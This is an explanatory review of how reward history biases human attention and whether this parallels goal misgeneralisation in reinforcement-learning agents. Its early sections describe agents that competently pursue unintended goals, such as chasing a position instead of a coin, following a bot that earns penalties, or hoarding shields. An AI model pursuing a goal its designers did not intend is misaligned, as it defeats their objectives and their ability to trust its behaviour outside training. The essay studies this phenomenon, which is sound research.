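# How reward history biases what agents attend to, and its role in goal misgeneralisation

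## What reward history, attention and goal misgeneralisation mean

People tend to keep noticing things that once brought them rewards. After months in which picking up a smartphone led to messages and news, the phone on the desk can distract its owner from work, even when it is switched off and the owner has resolved to leave it alone. *An Adaptive View of Attentional Control* (Anderson, 2021) gives the phone as an example of what psychologists call value-driven capture, which is involuntary attention to a stimulus because it was previously paired with reward. A person's reward history is the record of which stimuli or features reward has followed in the past, whatever they predict now.

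Artificial agents that learn from reward also have a reward history, and some of them fail in a way that looks related to human distraction. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues a goal nobody intended once its surroundings change. In the best-known case, a game agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end learned to run right, and it usually ran past the coin after researchers moved it. Whether the resemblance to human distraction is more than superficial depends partly on definitions, because psychologists and machine-learning researchers use "attention", "salience" and "goal" in different senses.

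### Three influences on what people attend to

A scene usually contains more than a person can process at once, so people process some parts at the expense of others. For a long time, psychologists explained this selection by two influences, goals and physical salience. Goal-directed attention follows what the person is trying to do, as when a shopper looking for apples searches for red things. Physical salience is how much a stimulus stands out from its surroundings before any learning. A flashing billboard, for example, can draw the eye of a driver who is trying to watch the road. The two influences can mix, as when the shopper, who chose to look for red things, involuntarily glances at a stranger's red shirt.

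Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes (2012) argued in *Top-down versus bottom-up attentional control* that goals and salience alone can't explain what people attend to. Among equally salient stimuli, one previously associated with reward can capture attention even when this conflicts with what the person is looking for. They therefore added a third influence, selection history, which is the effect on attention of having selected a stimulus before, with or without reward. In their account, goals, salience and selection history combine into a single priority map, which determines what gets selected.

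Reward history is one part of selection history, and other parts need no reward. People find a target faster if they have just found one like it, and a letter they have searched for over thousands of trials can distract them afterwards. An experiment on reward has to rule out these effects of repetition.

Some psychologists object to treating selection history as a third category. Gaspelin and Luck (2018), in *“Top-down” Does Not Mean “Voluntary”*, argued that Theeuwes had conflated the two terms in their title. Cognitive psychologists typically use "top-down" for any influence of context, learning or expectation, which includes selection history. A commentary titled *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* questioned whether such a broad third concept is useful. Both commentaries accept that selection history matters but dispute how to classify its effects.

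It is safer to define reward-shaped salience as a change in how strongly a feature (a colour, a shape, a position) draws processing because of its past pairing with reward, rather than as a change in how vivid the feature looks. McKinney, Stilwell and Anderson (2025), in *Selection history upweights and downweights attentional priority without modulating perceived salience*, reported that history changes a stimulus's priority but not its apparent salience.

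### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. At each step the program, or agent, receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A reward function, usually written by the designers, then returns a number. Training updates the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network and an update is a small change to its internal weights. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return,

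$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Reward changes the network's weights only through these updates. Some agents can also observe their past reward, but once training stops, nothing they observe changes the weights that their reward history produced. Reward scores what the agent does, regardless of why it does it. If several policies earn equally good reward in every training situation, reward cannot distinguish between them, a condition known as underspecification. Their rewards can differ only under distribution shift, when the agent faces conditions different from those in training.

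### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition of goal misgeneralisation. Designers train an agent on a reward $R$, the intended objective. When conditions change, the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward $R'$, its behavioural objective, and so earns little of $R$.

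*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that separates goal misgeneralisation from a loss of competence. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and during training an expert bot showed it the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. It scored worse than it would have by standing still, although its observations included the reward it was receiving.

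The reward was also specified correctly, since the agent had only ever earned it for the correct order. A misgeneralising agent scores poorly on a correctly specified reward, whereas an agent with a badly specified one scores well while behaving in a way its designers dislike.

"Acting capably towards some goal" is vague, and Langosco and colleagues made it precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through its environment. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function, the other as a device, a fixed rule with no goal:

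$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior weight on each possible reward function $R$ or device $d$. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the paths it takes there. In a small grid world, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments grow, so in practice researchers judge by watching behaviour.

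Shah and colleagues offered a looser definition that applies to any learning system. Under their definition, a model misgeneralises when its behaviour in a new setting fits a goal other than the intended one, even though it is capable of the intended behaviour, meaning that a little tuning would bring it out. The model need not represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training rarely separates the intended goal from the wrong one. Call a training situation distinguishing if an agent pursuing the wrong goal there can lose a substantial amount of the intended reward. Suppose such situations make up a share $\alpha$ of training, the two goals agree in all the others, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy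 that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training can end with any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, it can end with this one. The policy can then do badly in deployment, where distinguishing situations may be common.

The theorem shows that the failure can happen but, by design, not which of the acceptable policies training will find. That depends on the biases of the network and the training method, and reward-shaped salience might be part of the explanation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples while monsters chased it, in 25-step episodes where monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples, although picking up a shield had never directly earned it any reward.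 This behaviour alone fits three explanations. The network may have come to process shields more strongly, it may have come to value them more, or "collect shields" may simply have been easier to learn than "collect shields while monsters are present". Langosco and colleagues lean towards ease of learning in general, and expect agents to pick up substitute goals that rest on simpler features or bring more frequent reward.

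### Three things called attention

In psychology, attention means selecting what to process when capacity is limited. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes it as the flexible control of limited computational resources. Experimenters usually measure how strongly an irrelevant stimulus captures attention by how much it slows responses to a target or makes them less accurate.

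When people say that a game-playing network "attends to" a coin, they often mean only that its output depends on the coin. Researchers can estimate this dependence by deleting part of the input and recording how the output changes, or by computing the size of the gradient, $\left|\partial y/\partial x_i\right|$, which measures how quickly the output $y$ changes with the input $x_i$. A saliency map plots these estimates over an image. Attention in this sense need not be a limited resource, since a network may process every pixel at every step and can depend more on one feature without depending less on another.

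The third usage belongs to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each token, a word or piece of a word, yields three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

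with $d_k$ the length of a key. Many of these calculations, called heads, run side by side in every layer.

A high attention weight is poor evidence that a model has picked something out the way an eye settles on a face. Lindsay notes that self-attention has no obvious component driven by the needs of the task. It builds a good encoding of the input, and its closest counterpart in psychology may be priming, where one stimulus alters how a person encodes the next. *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention* (Mehrani and Tsotsos, 2023) reports the finding in its title for models that process images.

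Attention weights can also be large where they have little effect. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt the language model Llama 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on a marker at the start of the text, which carries little meaning. In one head they examined closely in a smaller model, Gemma 7B, the value attached to that marker was the smallest of all, so a large weight on it changed very little. Each head also has its own weights, so the result can depend on which head is chosen. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared transformers with human eye movements and, out of 32 heads in each model, reported the one that matched people best.

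Attention weights do not reliably show which inputs a model's output depends on. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined a text classifier that had judged a film review negative while giving the word "waste" a high weight. When they moved the weight to other words, including "was", the prediction stayed nearly the same. Across their tasks, the weights generally agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. The models were mostly older recurrent networks, and agreement was much better in simpler ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the test changed the weights separately from the parameters that compute them, and so treated them as independent of the model. Their argument leaves attention weights as one possible explanation of an output, though not the only one. In *Interpreting Transformers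 Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude from this debate that weights are useful for forming hypotheses, but that a causal claim needs an intervention, such as removing a head and measuring what changes.

Machines can have attention in the psychologist's sense. Lindsay describes image-recognition networks that receive only a small patch of a picture at a time and must select the next patch, much as people do by moving their eyes. But the designers of these networks deliberately limited how much of the picture they receive at once.

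### Four tests

The controls in human experiments suggest what evidence would show a comparable bias in a machine. The four tests below are provisional, not an established standard in either field. For humans, they draw on studies that *A value-driven mechanism of attentional selection* (Anderson, 2013) reviews, starting with the first capture experiment, in which people earned money for finding circles of certain colours.

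1. The bias must depend on reward, and not only on exposure or past selection. The same training without payment abolished the distraction.
2. It must outlast the reward. The researchers looked for distraction in a later phase that paid nothing.
3. It must work against the current goal. In that phase people had to find an odd shape and ignore colour.
4. Altering the cue must change behaviour. The researchers compared trials with and without a once-paid colour, and varied which colour had paid more from person to person.

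Testing whether reward shaped what a machine attends to requires a second agent that sees the same things but is rewarded differently. Swapping which feature is rewarded is especially informative. If agents favour colour over shape whichever of the two was rewarded, colour was probably just easier to learn.

A habit that persists after the reward changes is meaningful only if the agent is still learning, because a frozen policy keeps all its habits. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that learned continuously in a world where trees regrow slowly once few are left. It became good at chopping, stripped most of its environments bare, and got almost no reward for a long period before it learned to limit its chopping.

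The test about the current goal is the hardest to apply to artificial agents. In a capture experiment, a person is looking for a shape, and the coloured circle interrupts the search. A misgeneralising agent may not be interrupted, because the wrong goal is the only one it has ever had, and that goal conflicts only with what its designers intended. The agent's failure to earn reward is therefore weak evidence that it was distracted. A closer parallel would be an agent that demonstrably pursues one goal and is slowed or diverted by a feature left over from another.

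Altering the cue is far easier in software than in a laboratory, because a researcher can delete the coin or repaint the wall and run the same level again. If the agent's behaviour changes, its output depends on the cue, but this doesn't show whether the network processes the cue more strongly or assigns it a higher value.

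## Coloured circles that kept distracting people after the payments stopped

*Value-driven attentional capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011) gave the first clear demonstration of value-driven capture, using coloured circles to test 26 people at Johns Hopkins University. Earlier experiments had paired reward with more complex stimuli, such as faces and words, and had found no distraction once those stimuli became irrelevant. This experiment paired reward with colour, a much simpler feature.

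### From paid colours to unpaid shapes

Each training trial began with a white cross on a black screen. About half a second later, six circles appeared around it, all in different colours. Exactly one circle, the target, was red or green. It contained a short white line, and the person pressed one key if the line was vertical and another if it was horizontal. The lines in the other five circles were tilted, so they matched neither key. People had 600 milliseconds (ms) to respond. After a correct response, the screen showed what they had just earned and their total so far.

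One of the two colours usually paid more, red for half of the people and green for the other half. A correct response to the high-value colour earned 5 cents on 80% of trials and 1 cent on the rest, while the low-value colour had the opposite proportions. The average payments were therefore

$$0.8\times 5+0.2\times 1=4.2\ \text{cents}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times 5+0.8\times 1=1.8\ \text{cents}.$$

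Nobody told the participants about this difference, so they could learn it only from experience over 1,008 trials. Colour was unrelated to which key was correct, so participants could not have learned from the payments to favour a particular key.

People then completed 480 trials without payment. They now looked for the odd shape out, either a circle among five diamonds or a diamond among five circles, and again reported the line inside it. Each shape still had its own colour, but the researchers told people to ignore colour, and the target was never red or green. On half of the trials, one of the other five shapes, the distractor, was red or green.

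People took 665 ms on average to respond without a distractor, 673 ms when the low-value colour was present and 681 ms when the high-value colour was present. Their error rates hardly differed, so taking longer did not make them more accurate.

### Why a cost of 16 ms matters

The high-value colour slowed people's responses by 16 ms, or about 2.4%, which nobody would notice in daily life. The delay matters because the older account, in which only goals and physical salience guide attention, predicts no delay. People were looking for the odd shape, which was also the most conspicuous item on the screen. A red circle stood out no more than a blue one, since every item had its own colour, and the task gave people no reason to look for red.

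The researchers had made capture as unlikely as they could, so we can infer little from the 16 ms slowdown about how distracting a once-rewarded object might be when it is also conspicuous or resembles what a person is looking for.

A small average slowdown can also come from a few long lapses among many unaffected trials. To check, Anderson and colleagues looked at the fastest quarter of each person's responses. Even these were slower when the high-value colour was present, which suggests it interfered fairly consistently.

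Red and green distractors had little effect on eight people who did the shape search without any training. They took 698 ms with no distractor, 696 ms with a red one and 700 ms with a green one. Eight people are too few to rule out a difference of several milliseconds, but a colour being naturally eye-catching can't explain why the high-value colour slowed people more than the low-value one, because red and green swapped roles between participants.

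The valuable colour might also have slowed people by holding up processing in general, wherever they were attending. To test this, the team examined trials that had no distractor but came straight after a trial with a high-value one. People were 66 ms slower when the target appeared where the distractor had just been than when it appeared elsewhere. Conspicuous distractors leave a similar after-effect, which researchers attribute to attention going to a place, withdrawing from it and then being slow to return. This is good evidence that the distractor drew attention to its location. But the paper reports the comparison only for high-value distractors, so on its own it doesn't show that money was the reason.

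The effect also appeared after shorter training. In another experiment, 24 new people did only 240 training trials, with payments doubled to 10 and 2 cents, and then 240 test trials. Their response times were almost the same as the first group's, at 667, 675 and 682 ms. Nineteen of them came back 4 to 21 days later and repeated the shape search without further training. They were faster overall, at 614, 624 and 630 ms, but the order was unchanged.

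Some people were much more distractible than others. Anderson and colleagues measured visual working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind, by briefly showing people four, six or eight coloured squares and then asking whether a single square had changed colour. They estimated capacity as

$$K=N(H-F),$$

where $N$ is the number of squares, $H$ is the share of changes a person detected and $F$ is the share of unchanged squares that the person wrongly called changed. People with lower capacity were more distracted by the high-value colour, with a correlation of −0.47 in both the long and the short experiment. They weren't simply slower people, since capacity was unrelated to response time when no distractor was present. Impulsive people were also more distracted after the long training, but not after the short one. The researchers suggested that this link might depend on well-practised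 habits, though two samples of about 25 people could easily disagree by chance.

### Paid for, or merely searched for?

Red and green had been worth money, but people had also spent a thousand trials looking for them. After that much practice, they might keep looking for those colours out of habit, or even on purpose.

To separate the two explanations, Anderson and colleagues gave 10 new people the same 1,008 training trials without paying them for each response. Participants saw only whether they were correct and received a flat $25, about what the first group had earned. In the shape search, they took 602 ms without a distractor, 606 ms with a red one and 593 ms with a green one. The team concluded that the distraction in the main experiment could only have come from the reward.

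A sample of 10 people is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it can easily miss an effect of a few milliseconds. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another also doesn't show that the groups differ. The paper didn't directly test whether the high-value colour was more distracting than the low-value one. That comparison is more informative than the comparison with no distractor, because the same people had searched for both colours equally often.

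*Components of reward-driven attentional capture* (Sha and Jiang, 2015) addressed both weaknesses. In its first experiment, 24 students searched for two target colours over 768 trials without earning money. When they returned the next day to search for odd-one-out shapes, the old target colours slowed them down. In an earlier experiment, Wang, Yu and Zhou had also found capture after unpaid training, though it was weaker than after paid training.

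Sha and Jiang then trained 48 people with points, which they later converted into a bonus of $2 to $4. For half of the group, one colour usually earned 10 points and the other usually earned 1. For the other half, one colour always earned 10 and the other always earned nothing. People responded faster to the more rewarding colour from the first block of training, so the points did affect their behaviour. In the later shape search, both colours slowed people down, but response times for the two differed by only 2 ms in one version and 7.5 ms in the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The colours also slowed people trained with points no more than those trained without them.

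Sha and Jiang accepted that reward influences attention while it is offered, but argued that most of what carried over into the new task came from having searched for the colours. They allowed that finding a target may itself be satisfying, so that "unpaid" training still involves a kind of reward, but thought that calling every such effect "reward" would blur different sources of learning. The distinction is even harder to draw for an artificial agent, because its signal that it has found the right thing is often the reward itself.

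Anderson's laboratory replied in 2017 by repeating the 240-trial version with 40 people. Participants responded in 688 ms without a distractor, 689 ms with the low-value colour and 698 ms with the high-value colour. The high-value colour slowed them significantly more than the low-value one, even though they had searched for both equally often. Another 40 people, trained without payment, responded in 674 ms without a distractor and 673 ms with one. The difference between these groups was also significant.

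A third group of 40 took a test designed to make an old search habit as hard as possible to break. They searched for one colour without payment, then for the other in displays that looked the same as before. The old target colour still did not slow them down.

The reply also pooled the 2011 data from the 50 people in the two paid experiments. The high-value colour had been significantly more distracting than the low-value colour (p = 0.034). Capture was also significantly greater than in the unpaid group, but that comparison still depended on the same 10 people.

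These results make value the better explanation of capture in the original procedure, though by a narrow margin. The difference between the two colours had a standardised size of 0.36 in the replication and 0.31 in the older data. By the laboratory's own calculation, an experiment with 40 people has only a 55% chance of detecting an effect that small. A standard approximation for the number of people needed for an 80% chance is

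$$n\approx\frac{7.85}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the standardised effect, and this gives about 70 people. Sha and Jiang's 48 participants would have had a chance of a little over 60%, so their failure to find a difference isn't surprising even if the effect is real. The replication also had a weakness in its comparison of paid and unpaid training, since the paid group came from Johns Hopkins and the unpaid group from Texas A&M University. The comparison of high-value and low-value colours avoids that problem.

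It's less clear why Sha and Jiang found capture without any payment. Their unpaid training was more than three times as long as the replication's, and their participants slept between training and test. A computer voice also told people when they were wrong and asked them to be accurate, which might have acted as a mild punishment. Long training is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the original control group trained even longer and showed no capture. Anderson's laboratory pointed out that a bonus of a few dollars might be too small to produce the missing difference between high and low reward, since its own participants had earned about $13.

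Searching for a colour and earning money for finding it may well both bias attention later. *Selection history* (Failing and Theeuwes, 2017) treats reward as one of several kinds of past experience that bias attention. On that view, the dispute is mostly about how much each contributes in a particular task.

### The average effect, and what changes it

Effects this small are easier to estimate by combining many experiments. *Reward-Driven Distraction* (Rusz, Le Pelley and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis that drew on 91 of them. *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture* (Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the meta-analysis's overall estimate as a standardised mean difference of 0.35, or about a third of a standard deviation. This is close to the figures from Anderson's laboratory. In 71 of the experiments, even the less valuable distractor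 had signalled some reward, so the two distractors did not differ in whether they had been rewarded at all.

The size of the effect varied significantly with the task, how researchers measured distraction, and which laboratory ran the experiment. Effects tended to be larger in visual search tasks like the one with the circles and in tasks that showed a rapid stream of pictures. Effects were smaller in tasks that tested visual memory, asked for a judgement or used a cue to direct attention to a location.

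The three overlap, so it is hard to say which is responsible. The supplement to *Reward-driven distraction* shows that Le Pelley's laboratory, which reported larger effects on average, used only visual search and rapid picture streams. Direct measures of attention, mostly eye tracking, came almost entirely from two laboratories. Studies with direct measures also had bigger differences between rewards. The low reward averaged 8% of the high one, compared with 17% in studies that used indirect measures such as response times.

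The evidence is also narrower than one might expect from 91 experiments, because 65 used colour as the rewarded feature and 49 came from just three laboratories. But the effect did not depend significantly on how long people trained or how physically salient the distractor was. Nor did it depend significantly on whether people had earned the reward by responding to the cue or had merely seen the cue when a reward was available. That last factor should have mattered a good deal if capture were only a leftover search habit.

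### Colours nobody had to look for

A training task devised by Mine and Saiki separates earning rewards from searching more directly. *Distraction driven by reward history* (De Cesarei, Mastria and Codispoti, 2026) used it with two kinds of reward. People saw a row of letters such as RRVRR, all in one colour, and pressed a key according to the middle letter. The colour didn't help them choose the key. One colour usually brought a high reward, another usually a low one, and a third none.

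In the unrewarded test that followed, people saw six digits, five of them identical, and reported whether the different one was odd or even. One of the five identical digits was red, green or blue, and everything else was white. This coloured distractor therefore stood out, unlike the coloured shapes in the 2011 experiment.

The first experiment used sums of money as rewards for 69 people, but only 13 received the money. The sums were symbolic for the other 56, and the researchers found no sign that this made a difference. In the second experiment, 110 people watched a minute of pictures of plastic pollution in the sea, then earned points towards a donation to an association that fights it. Three nets hauling plastic out of the water meant a high reward, and one net a low reward.

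On average across all trials, the distractor's past value made no significant difference in either experiment. Both samples were large for this research, so the result counts against the idea that a once-rewarded colour always distracts more.

Response times did depend on the previous trial. People responded 14 ms faster in the first experiment and 17 ms faster in the second when the distractor had the same colour as on the previous trial, regardless of that colour's reward value. After a trial with an unrewarded distractor, both rewarded colours slowed people more than the unrewarded colour did, but the high-reward colour slowed them no more than the low-reward one. After a trial with a rewarded distractor, rewarded colours in general no longer slowed people more than the unrewarded colour did.

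When one unrewarded distractor follows another, the colour repeats, and repetition alone makes people faster. The rewarded colours might therefore have seemed distracting only because the colour had changed. De Cesarei and colleagues had a comparison in which the colour always changed. Across all 179 people, responses were slower when the distractor changed from an unrewarded colour to a rewarded one than when it changed in the opposite direction. Reward history therefore had some effect on how distracting the colours were, even though nobody had ever needed to search for them.

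Even so, the trace has two possible explanations. The rewarded colour may have drawn attention when it appeared, or a rewarded distractor on the previous trial may have made people more wary of distraction. De Cesarei and colleagues favour an account that allows for both, in which seeing a distracting feature again reactivates a protective setting that keeps the feature from recapturing attention.

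People in the second experiment also filled in two questionnaires about their attitudes to the environment. If distraction simply followed how much a person valued the reward, those who cared most about pollution should have been the most distracted. The researchers found no such difference, but with only about 37 people in each third of the scale, they could have missed a modest one.

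## Distractors that cost people money when they look, and whether people must know the rule

People had earned money by finding the red and green circles, so their later distraction could have been a leftover habit of attending to those colours. Psychologists call this instrumental learning, because the reward depends on what the learner does. In Pavlovian learning, the reward follows a signal whatever the learner does. Le Pelley, Pearson and colleagues (2015), in *When goals conflict with values*, separated the two with a task in which attending to the valuable colour never earned money and could lose it.

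### Losing a reward by looking at its signal

People again searched for an odd shape, such as a grey diamond among grey circles. On some trials one of the circles was red or blue. This coloured circle was never the target, but its colour signalled whether a fast, correct answer would earn a high or a low reward. A slow answer forfeited the money, so people had good reason to ignore the colour, especially when the reward was high. They still answered more slowly when the colour signalled a high reward.

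In the eye-tracking version, people earned the reward by moving their eyes quickly to the diamond. If they looked at the coloured circle on the way, the computer cancelled the payment. People looked at the high-value circle more often than at the low-value one, so they lost large rewards more often than small ones.

The lapses are fairly rare. In a later experiment with this design, 49 students looked at the distractor on 12.9% of trials when it signalled 10 cents and on 10.0% when it signalled 1 cent. Another 49 students each received the same sequence of trials and cancellations as a partner in the first group, regardless of where they looked. They looked at the high-value distractor on 16.4% of trials and at the low-value one on 10.0%. The difference between the groups was only just significant, but it suggests that people learn both what a colour signals and what looking at it costs,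 and that the signal has the stronger influence.

A habit learned through reward can't explain this pattern, because nobody had earned anything by looking at the coloured circle. If only the consequences of looking shaped attention, people should have become better at avoiding the high-value colour than the low-value one. Physical salience can't explain the pattern either, since each distractor was the only coloured shape on the screen when it appeared.

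The design also separates noticing a cue more from valuing an action more. Looking at the high-value circle was the worst thing a person could do on that trial, so a learner that chose its eye movements purely by expected payoff would have looked there least.

### Could people have been looking on purpose?

People who didn't know that looking at the distractor cancelled the payment might have looked at it deliberately. To rule this out, Watson, Pearson and colleagues (2019), in *Capture and Control*, told 30 students the rule in advance and asked questions to check that they understood it. The colour of the distractor, a circle, showed whether they could win 500 points or 10, but they would win nothing if they looked at the circle before the diamond. The students still looked at the circle more often when its colour signalled 500 points.

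The students also had to remember either one digit or five while they searched. In this experiment and a second one, the high-value distractor drew more looks when the memory task was harder. If people had been choosing to look at it, it is not obvious why a harder memory task would make them look more often. The result makes more sense if they were using mental effort to resist the distractor and the harder task left them with less of it.

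*Don't let it distract you* (Failing and Theeuwes, 2017) describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment by the same group in which every shape had its own colour, so the one that signalled the reward no longer stood out. People still looked at it more when the reward was high, despite a warning that looking at it would cancel the payment. The bias was especially clear in the eye movements that started soonest, which left little time to decide where to look.

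But people may have looked at the distractor because its colour was their only way of finding out what the trial was worth. Some evidence supports this. *Prospective Distractor Information Reduces Reward-Related Attentional Capture* compared trials that began with a general instruction and trials that began with information about the coming distractor. The gap between looks at high-reward and low-reward distractors was much smaller when people had that information. When Failing and Theeuwes used a tone before each display to signal the reward, people responded faster on high-reward trials, and the valuable colour no longer slowed them. The researchers suspect that advance notice of a large reward helped people prepare to resist distraction, so the result doesn't prove that people had been looking for information.

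Munneke, Belopolsky and Theeuwes (2016), in *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention*, gave people a pointer that always showed where the target would appear. In their first experiment, 12 people took 519 ms to respond without a coloured distractor and between 530 and 532 ms with one, whether it signalled a high reward, a low reward or none. The researchers thought that people might have been monitoring the screen for signs of a reward instead of concentrating on where the pointer showed. In a later experiment, distractors were common but seldom signalled a reward. People ignored the ones that signalled no reward, but the others still captured their attention.

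Since looking at the distractor cancelled the payment, people can't have been looking at it as a strategy to earn more. They may still have wanted to know what was at stake, but that can't be the whole explanation, because distractors also capture attention when there is no longer any reward to find out about.

### Rewards that arrived without any response

In Le Pelley's task, people still had to find the diamond quickly to receive the money. Bucker and Theeuwes (2016), in *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, removed this link between performance and payment. In their experiment, 24 people watched a cross in the centre of the screen and pressed a key whenever it rotated. Between rotations, six shapes appeared around the cross, one of them blue or yellow. A message and the sound of falling coins then announced a gift of 10 cents after one colour and 1 cent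 after the other. The researchers told people that the shapes were irrelevant to the task and that they would be paid whatever they did. After 96 displays, everyone had received the same €5.28.

In the unpaid test that followed, people searched for an odd shape, and on two-thirds of trials a distractor appeared in one of the two colours. They took about as long when the distractor was in the high-value colour (772 ms) as when it was in the low-value colour (768 ms), but they were less accurate with the high-value colour (80%) than with the low-value one (82%).

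A coloured shape to one side of the screen can draw attention by itself, so the gifts might still have rewarded people for shifting attention towards it. In a second experiment, Bucker and Theeuwes therefore showed a single coloured shape in the centre, where people were already looking. This time, the 24 people whose data they analysed were slower with the high-value colour (729 ms against 720 ms), but their accuracy did not differ significantly.

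The researchers combined speed and accuracy by dividing each person's average response time by their proportion of correct answers. On this measure, people were significantly less efficient with the high-value colour in both experiments (984 against 953 ms in the first, 924 against 898 ms in the second). The evidence is modest, because the samples were small and the effect appeared in accuracy in the first experiment but in speed in the second. It is still the most direct evidence that a colour can come to attract attention just by appearing before a reward. Curiosity about the payment can't easily explain the results either, because the researchers had told people that the test paid nothing.

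### Does the learning need awareness?

People may need to notice that a colour is valuable before it distracts them, even if they then can't stop it from doing so. Similarly, an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it, but first had to learn how.

After one experiment, Le Pelley and colleagues asked people which colour had signalled the higher reward. Most knew, but those who didn't also showed capture, which suggested that the learning didn't require awareness. *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness* (Garre-Frutos, Lupiáñez and Vadillo, 2025) disputes that inference. The experiment had lasted 1,728 trials over three days, and people who know the rule can show capture after only 40, so some of the "unaware" people might have noticed the rule early and forgotten it by the end. A short awareness test is also imprecise, so the people who fail it will probably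 include some who knew the answer.

Failing and Theeuwes had already found signs that knowing the rule matters. They gave every circle its own colour and told 18 people only that speed and accuracy would earn money and that the amounts weren't random. After 600 trials, people took 494 ms to respond with either the high-value or the low-value distractor. In earlier experiments, where the researchers had told people what the colours meant, the high-value distractor had slowed them down.

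Next, they made the rule easier to spot by colouring only two of the shapes, and again explained nothing. Of 36 people, 23 later said they had been aware of the high-reward colour, and 21 of those named it correctly. Those 23 took 590 ms with the high-value distractor and 575 ms with the low-value one. The 13 who said they had guessed took 619 and 622 ms. Knowing the rule may have caused the capture, or people who happened to look at the coloured shapes more may have been more likely both to learn the bias and to notice the rule.

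Being told the rule isn't sufficient either, because people also had to experience the pairings of colour and value. In another of their experiments, the two colours exchanged values in every block of 120 trials, and the researchers told people each time. The extra delay caused by the newly valuable colour was still absent in the first 20 trials of a block, and it tended to grow until the last 20.

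### What changed when researchers explained the rule

To test the effect of knowledge properly, researchers have to decide who receives it. Garre-Frutos and colleagues first established what happens when nobody does. In their online version of Le Pelley's task, a correct answer in under a second earned

$$\text{points}=0.1\times(1000-t)\times m,$$

where $t$ is the response time in milliseconds and $m$ is 10 for the high-value colour and 1 for the low-value colour. Someone who answered in 700 ms earned 300 points or 30, and every further 10 ms of delay cost 10 points or 1.

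The researchers analysed responses from 82 students who had completed 288 trials without being told what the colours meant. The high-value colour slowed them by only 1.39 ms more than the low-value one, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.15 to 6.93 ms. That interval is compatible with a small effect, but not with one as large as the same laboratory had found in people who had been told what the colours meant. The distractors did affect the students, since even the low-value one slowed them by about 17 ms compared with no coloured distractor. Only 40 of the 82 judged afterwards that the high-value colour had earned them more.

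In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive an explanation or not, and analysed 81 in each group. They told the instructed group that one colour marked "bonus trials" worth ten times as many points, and tested them on this before they began. The high-value colour slowed the instructed group by an extra 14.73 ms (interval 8.74 to 20.7) and the uninstructed group by an extra 3.91 ms (−2.18 to 10). This difference was significant, so telling people about the bonus increased the slowing on the trials that offered it.

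Capture built up with practice in this experiment, as it usually does, which fits learning better than two other explanations that Garre-Frutos and colleagues consider. Instructed people may have been trying so hard to ignore the colour that they kept thinking about it, or they may have been checking for bonus trials. The researchers point out that either should produce capture from the start.

The awareness ratings are harder to interpret. People estimated what share of their points had come from each colour. The correct answer for the high-value colour was roughly 91%, since it appeared as often as the other colour and was worth ten times as many points. The instructed group's average estimate was 68% and the uninstructed group's was 56%. Even people who had passed a test on the rule were far from the correct figure, so the rating seems to be a poor measure of what they knew. That may be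 why it did not significantly predict overall capture in either group. In both experiments, however, capture grew over the session among uninstructed people with higher ratings.

The researchers then combined 59 results from studies that used this type of task. Capture was significantly weaker where people had not been told the rule, even though those studies tended to train people for longer. Across the uninstructed studies, the average standardised effect was 0.17 (interval 0.04 to 0.31), and it was larger after longer training. However, a Bayesian analysis of the same studies favoured no effect by about four to one. Because the two analyses disagree, it is safer to conclude that explaining the rule greatly strengthens the learning than that nobody can learn without it.

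### Attending to a colour without knowing its value

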